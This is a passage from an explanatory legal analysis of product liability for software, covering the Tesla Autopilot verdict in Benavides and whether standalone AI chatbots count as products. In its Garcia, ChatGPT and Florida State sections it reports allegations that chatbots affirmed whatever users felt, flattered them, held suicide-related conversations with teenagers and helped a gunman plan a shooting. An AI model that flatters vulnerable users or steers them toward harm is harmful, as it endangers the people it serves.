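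Tesla's best answer concerned the emergency brakes. Moore never firmly concluded that they should have come on. Cummings could not tell whether they had failed on their own or Autopilot had suppressed them, because the systems were interdependent. If the whole case had rested on a malfunction, as *Bookout* did, that uncertainty might have defeated it, but the complaints about roads and monitoring did not depend on proving a malfunction.

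Florida's statute also helps Tesla more against the braking theory than against the other two, because other companies were already selling cars with geofencing and driver-facing cameras. The technical knowledge for those existed, even if few companies used it. The statute only requires jurors to consider the state of the art, so they can still find a defect.

### What Tesla contested

Throughout the motion, Tesla treated the Model S as the product and argued that it was not defective. Its lawyers raised nearly every other objection available but did not argue that Autopilot fell outside product liability because it was software. On warnings, they said a paper manual would have made no difference, since McGee testified that he had never read the manuals for his other cars. They also said his car had given him one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. Bloom's order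 records an alert 66 seconds before impact and then nothing until Autopilot shut itself off in the last two seconds, so most of the alerts must have come early in that period.

Tesla also challenged three kinds of evidence. The plaintiffs had accused it of hiding data from the car, although Bloom had found no bad faith. They had quoted Musk's predictions about future self-driving cars, which McGee had never heard. And they had told the jury about other Autopilot crashes that Tesla considered too different to be relevant. If an appeals court agrees with Tesla on any of these points, it could order a new trial without deciding whether the design was defective.

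### The damages

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Under comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage, Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla argued that it should pay no punitive damages at all, and proposed lower limits in case Bloom disagreed:

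| Outcome | Compensation (millions) | Punitive damages (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment after the verdict | $42.57 | $200 | $242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 | $127.71 | $170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 | $42.57 | $85.14 |
| Equal amounts, after a cut in compensation | About $23 | About $23 | About $46 |

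Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Only the last of these outcomes would cost it less than that settlement.

The three-times limit comes from a Florida statute that caps punitive damages at three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant". The dispute is over which figure to multiply. If it is the full $129 million in compensation, the cap is $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs were "awarded" only what the judgment ordered Tesla to pay. Otherwise, it said, a company 1 percent at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. The one-times limit comes from the U.S. Constitution. In 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the compensation.

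Tesla's argument against any punitive damages relied on another Autopilot case. Jeremy Banner's estate sued over a crash in a 2018 Model 3, with similar complaints about unsuitable roads, driver monitoring and warnings. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in February 2025, the Florida District Court of Appeal refused to let the estate seek punitive damages. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The court found that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse.

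Before the trial, Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because she thought the court there had no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers or could have fixed them. She also noted that the case had not got past the pleadings. Tesla replied that evidence too weak to justify making the claim could not be enough to win it. In June 2026, in a case that did not involve Tesla, the Florida Supreme Court held that judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff asks to add a claim for punitive damages, according to a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That may weaken Tesla's reply, because the *Banner* decision could now carry less authority if the court there did weigh the evidence. Neither ruling affects whether Autopilot's design was defective.

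### The appeal

Bloom denied Tesla's motion in February 2026 and left the whole award in place. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

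The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

Four business groups filed another brief the same day, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that carmakers will respond by leaving such features out. This worry is reasonable for the braking theory, which would have required something no car could do in 2019, but less persuasive for the lockouts, where the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict a feature it already sold. The groups also describe the Model S as the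 product and dispute whether it was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### How far the verdict reaches

If the verdict survives the appeal, it settles what Tesla owes these plaintiffs. It is not a precedent, so another jury could hear the same evidence about the same model and find for Tesla. The verdict also doesn't show which of the three design theories the jurors accepted, or whether the warnings alone persuaded them. Tesla used this uncertainty to argue that it should get a new trial if the evidence for even one theory was too weak. Bloom's ruling before the trial is more useful to other judges because she explained her reasons, although they don't have to follow it.

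The plaintiffs also had an advantage over most people who sue over Autopilot, because neither of them was driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected nothing in most states. In the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in California in 2023, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Another driver, Walter Huang, died when his car hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family just before trial for an undisclosed sum.

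Plaintiffs can also lose for lack of proof, even when the car counts as a product. A woman in New York claimed that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her 2021 Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed her case because she had no expert to testify that the screen was defective.

Tesla kept settling cases after the Florida verdict. One settlement concerned Genesis Mendoza, who died in California in February 2023 when his Model S, traveling at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a highway. His brother Caleb was badly hurt. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes that confidential settlement, reached in September 2026, and another that June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system.

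In May 2025 the judge in the Mendoza case, Vince Chhabria, had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed Autopilot's limits but allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. He considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. The Chinese report credits this ruling with pushing Tesla to settle, but Tesla did not settle until sixteen months later, after the Florida verdict. Unlike a strict product liability claim, a fraud claim does not require the plaintiff to show that anything was a product.

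## Do these cases make AI that is not built into a machine a product?

People who sue over a chatbot have no car or radiation machine to call defective. Their lawyers have to argue from those machines to standalone software, which a company supplies by itself, by download or over the internet. The argument runs as follows:

1. Makers of cars and medical devices already pay for injuries that their embedded software causes.
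2. The casing does not explain why the code was dangerous. At Yakima in 1987, a counter returned to zero and the program skipped a safety check. The metal around the computer had nothing to do with that mistake.
3. The law should therefore treat the same kind of code in the same way when a company supplies it without a casing.

The first step is true but narrow. Those makers pay because the machine was defective, and courts have rarely had to decide whether the code was a product in its own right. *Holbrook* came closest, but one of its two grounds was that the programming was part of the design of an assembly line. That ground would not apply to standalone software, which is not part of a machine.

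The second step is only partly true. The Therac-20 had the same software error that killed patients in the Therac-25, but its hardware made the error harmless. The argument is therefore most convincing for software that controls a physical device from outside, such as a phone app that sets the dose on an insulin pump, and least convincing for software that only produces text.

The practical reason for the third step is that, without it, a company could escape strict liability by moving code from the machine to a server. Turner and Richardson feared that a company could escape it in a similar way by moving safety functions into code.

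### Tangible things, services and ideas

Defendants answer that a product must be tangible, as section 19 of the Third Restatement generally requires. Bexis notes that many state statutes also limit products to tangible things, and judges have less freedom to depart from a statute than from a Restatement. Plaintiffs point to section 19's exception for things like electricity. A company that supplies identical copies of a program to millions of strangers arguably distributes it much as it would tangible goods. Plaintiffs have an easier task in Florida because the state follows the older section 402A, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term.

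Software companies also say that they provide a service, which section 19 excludes. The user of an online program never receives a copy, and the company can change the program at any time. But strict liability does not always depend on a sale. In 1994, the Florida Supreme Court extended it to companies that lease out defective products, for the same reasons that it applies to sellers. A company that keeps the only copy of a program is also the only one that can fix it. Still, a program that gives each user different advice is somewhat like a lawyer or a doctor, whom the law holds to a standard of reasonable care, not strict liability.

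The most difficult objection is that product liability law does not cover ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It described product liability law as "geared to the tangible world" and feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. But the judges distinguished earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products. They compared a chart to a compass, a tool that people use rather than read. They also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product, so both sides can cite *Winter*.

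The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied the objection to an algorithm in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). New Jersey courts used the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical model, to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the model after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man a court had released days earlier. The judges held that the model was not a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *An Algorithm for Predicting Recidivism Isn't a Product for Products Liability Purposes* quotes their reasoning that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" fall outside the definition, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious concerns under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judges also noted that the foundation did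 not distribute the model commercially.

*Rodgers* is weaker authority than it looks. The opinion is not binding precedent, and the American Law Institute notes that both parties accepted section 19's definition, so nobody argued for a broader one. The model also advised a judge, who could disregard it, whereas software that brakes a car acts directly.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations on the app Character.AI with chatbots that imitate fictional or invented people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that product liability law did not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

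In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She separated the allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, and did not let users exclude indecent content, and that the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design and not from the ideas expressed in it. One of her examples was a 2022 Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone who said the app had distracted the driver who hit them.

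Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. That caution is justified because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, she refused to send the question to an appeals court, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the decision a sign of a "possible shift" in its text, which is more careful than its title.

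Judge Bloom, another federal judge in Florida, heard *Benavides* in the same year, also under Florida law. The complaints were similar. Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and Character Technologies allegedly let children use an app that was unsafe for them. Bloom could start with whether the car was defective, while Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product. Conway's answer also prevented Garcia from basing a product claim on the ideas in the chatbot's messages, whereas the *Benavides* plaintiffs could complain about anything the car did or failed to do, including its failure to sound a warning.

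### Judging a platform feature by feature

Conway's method resembles one from the federal litigation over social media, in which families say platforms addicted and harmed their children. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California asked in November 2023 whether each function the plaintiffs challenged was a product, and declined to decide whether a whole platform was one. She compared missing parental controls, for example, to missing safety locks on ordinary goods. She separately dismissed claims about some other features, such as endless feeds, under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content.

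Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, presents *Garcia* as an extension of this approach to standalone AI. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should adopt it for social media, as a modern counterpart to the state's earlier expansions of consumer protection. Some California judges have ruled differently. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), the judge looked at Facebook as a whole and found it closer to a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, ruling on the state's coordinated *Social Media Cases* (2023), rejected the product liability claims but let the families sue for negligence.

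The feature-by-feature method has two weaknesses. It tends to merge whether something is a product with whether it was defective, since a judge looks for the product in the feature the plaintiff calls dangerous. In *Benavides*, by contrast, nobody asked whether Tesla's lockout was a product. The method also suits a chatbot less well than a social network. A network's age check is separate from what its users post, but a chatbot's human mannerisms exist only in the words it produces, so a complaint that it flatters people too much is about both design and content.

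In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog calls the verdict a significant precedent for the thousands of similar suits. The verdict does little to settle whether a platform is a product, because the jurors decided a negligence claim and did not have to answer that question. After this verdict, product status may matter less to families who can prove negligence.

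### The ChatGPT cases

The largest test so far is in San Francisco, where the Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve suits against OpenAI on February 3 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The order also paused any challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. The plaintiffs' lawyers had listed the features they considered defective, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt. One family, the Raines, relies on the consumer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

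OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that accepting this label would end the product claims, although the negligence claims could continue. The court had not decided the question by December 1, 2026, when The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let strict liability claims against OpenAI continue in a related federal suit, Courthouse News reported, but he was deciding whether to wait for the state cases, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

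The newest of these suits shows how hard it will be to separate design from ideas. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that its safeguards were inadequate for someone his age. A court following *Winter* would protect a book containing the same philosophy. The family's better argument is about the safeguards, because a company can check a user's age or end a conversation about suicide without judging any idea in it.

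### What legislators have done

The European Union has mostly settled this question by legislation. Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, "product" includes software. According to the recitals, this holds whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the user as a service. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

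The new directive allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, which would matter in a chatbot case. A court may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

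But the recitals also state that information is not a product, which leaves part of the American dispute open. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, and the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that harmful advice from a chatbot is information too. A claimant would answer that the program generating it is software, which the directive expressly covers.

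US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Until Congress passes such a law, whether stand-alone AI counts as a product will vary from state to state.

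### Four borderline cases

**A driving feature added by update or subscription.** Suppose a carmaker sends a new steering feature, for a monthly fee, to a car it sold two years ago. The code controls a car, so an injured person can claim that the car's design was defective. But a plaintiff must normally show that the product was defective when it left the maker, and this code arrived later. A court could treat the update as a new delivery. In *Holbrook*, it did not matter that the programmers had finished their work after the assembly line was installed. The monthly fee should not matter much either, because leased goods can already be subject to strict liability. The EU directive addresses the timing by keeping manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates within their control.

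Diagnostic software on a hospital computer is the best test of the argument from embedded software, because the same tumour-detecting program could run inside a scanner. Its errors would then be faults in the scanner. If it runs on the computer, the company could cite *Rodgers* and argue that the program only makes recommendations to a doctor. The patient could reply that the hospital uses the program as an instrument, like the compass in *Winter*. That reply is persuasive for a program that measures a scan, but less so for one that summarises medical articles. In a state that requires products to be tangible, the patient may have to prove negligence even though the FDA regulates the program as a medical device.

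Building software into a machine makes a product claim easier only when the machine's behaviour caused the injury. If a chatbot in a car's dashboard lights up the screen at the wrong moment and distracts the driver, the complaint is about the design of the car. But if the chatbot gives a passenger bad medical advice, the complaint is about information, and the carmaker could rely on *Winter*.

A robotaxi passenger buys a journey, which is a service, but the car is still a tangible object that someone made. If a separate manufacturer sold the car to the operator, the passenger can sue that manufacturer in the usual way. An operator that built the driving software for its own fleet could argue that it never sold a product. The passenger might respond that the operator's app is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge, Marcella McLaughlin, found that alleging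 this about Uber's app was enough at the pleading stage. That ruling is of limited use if the fault is in the steering rather than the booking app. In Europe the operator's argument would fail, since the directive also covers products that a company first puts into service itself. Someone hit by the robotaxi bought neither a car nor a ride, but Florida already lets bystanders bring strict liability claims.

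### What carries over from the machine cases

If a court accepts that standalone AI is a product, much of the reasoning about defects is easy to apply to it. Just as Tesla had to answer for drivers who predictably stopped watching the road, a chatbot company may have to answer for children who predictably ignore an age limit. The reasoning is harder to apply when a user deliberately commits a crime. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

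The relationship between design and warnings also applies to apps. McGee never read his manual, and many people never read an app's terms, so a plaintiff in either case will do better to argue for a safeguard that works even if the user reads nothing. In *Garcia*, however, Conway let the warning claim proceed because the boy's mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known about the danger.

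Marketing matters in the same way. The name "Autopilot" helped the plaintiffs against Tesla, and the widow in the Florida State suit cites OpenAI's own descriptions of ChatGPT as a product. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the states' accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. Juries can also divide fault between a company and a user, as one did between Tesla and McGee, but they may be reluctant to assign much fault to a child.

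Plaintiffs lose other advantages of the machine cases when the AI is not part of a physical object. They have to establish that the AI is a product, which Tesla never disputed. Causation is also harder to prove, because a car directly injures the person it hits, whereas a chatbot's words cause harm only through what a person thinks and does after reading them. Records of the conversations may help, but they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

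Plaintiffs may also find it difficult to propose a safer design, though less difficult than it seems. Developers cannot trace a particular answer to a particular line of code, and the National Law Review article on the consolidated cases quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But the *Benavides* plaintiffs never identified a coding error, and adding an age check or a referral to a human reviewer does not require understanding the model.

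A machine also usually has one obvious maker, while several companies may contribute to a chatbot. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component, and Conway allowed the claim because Google had allegedly supplied technology and computing power and helped integrate its models into the app. She added that the claim would not have been supported if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The case settled before anyone had to prove what each company had contributed.
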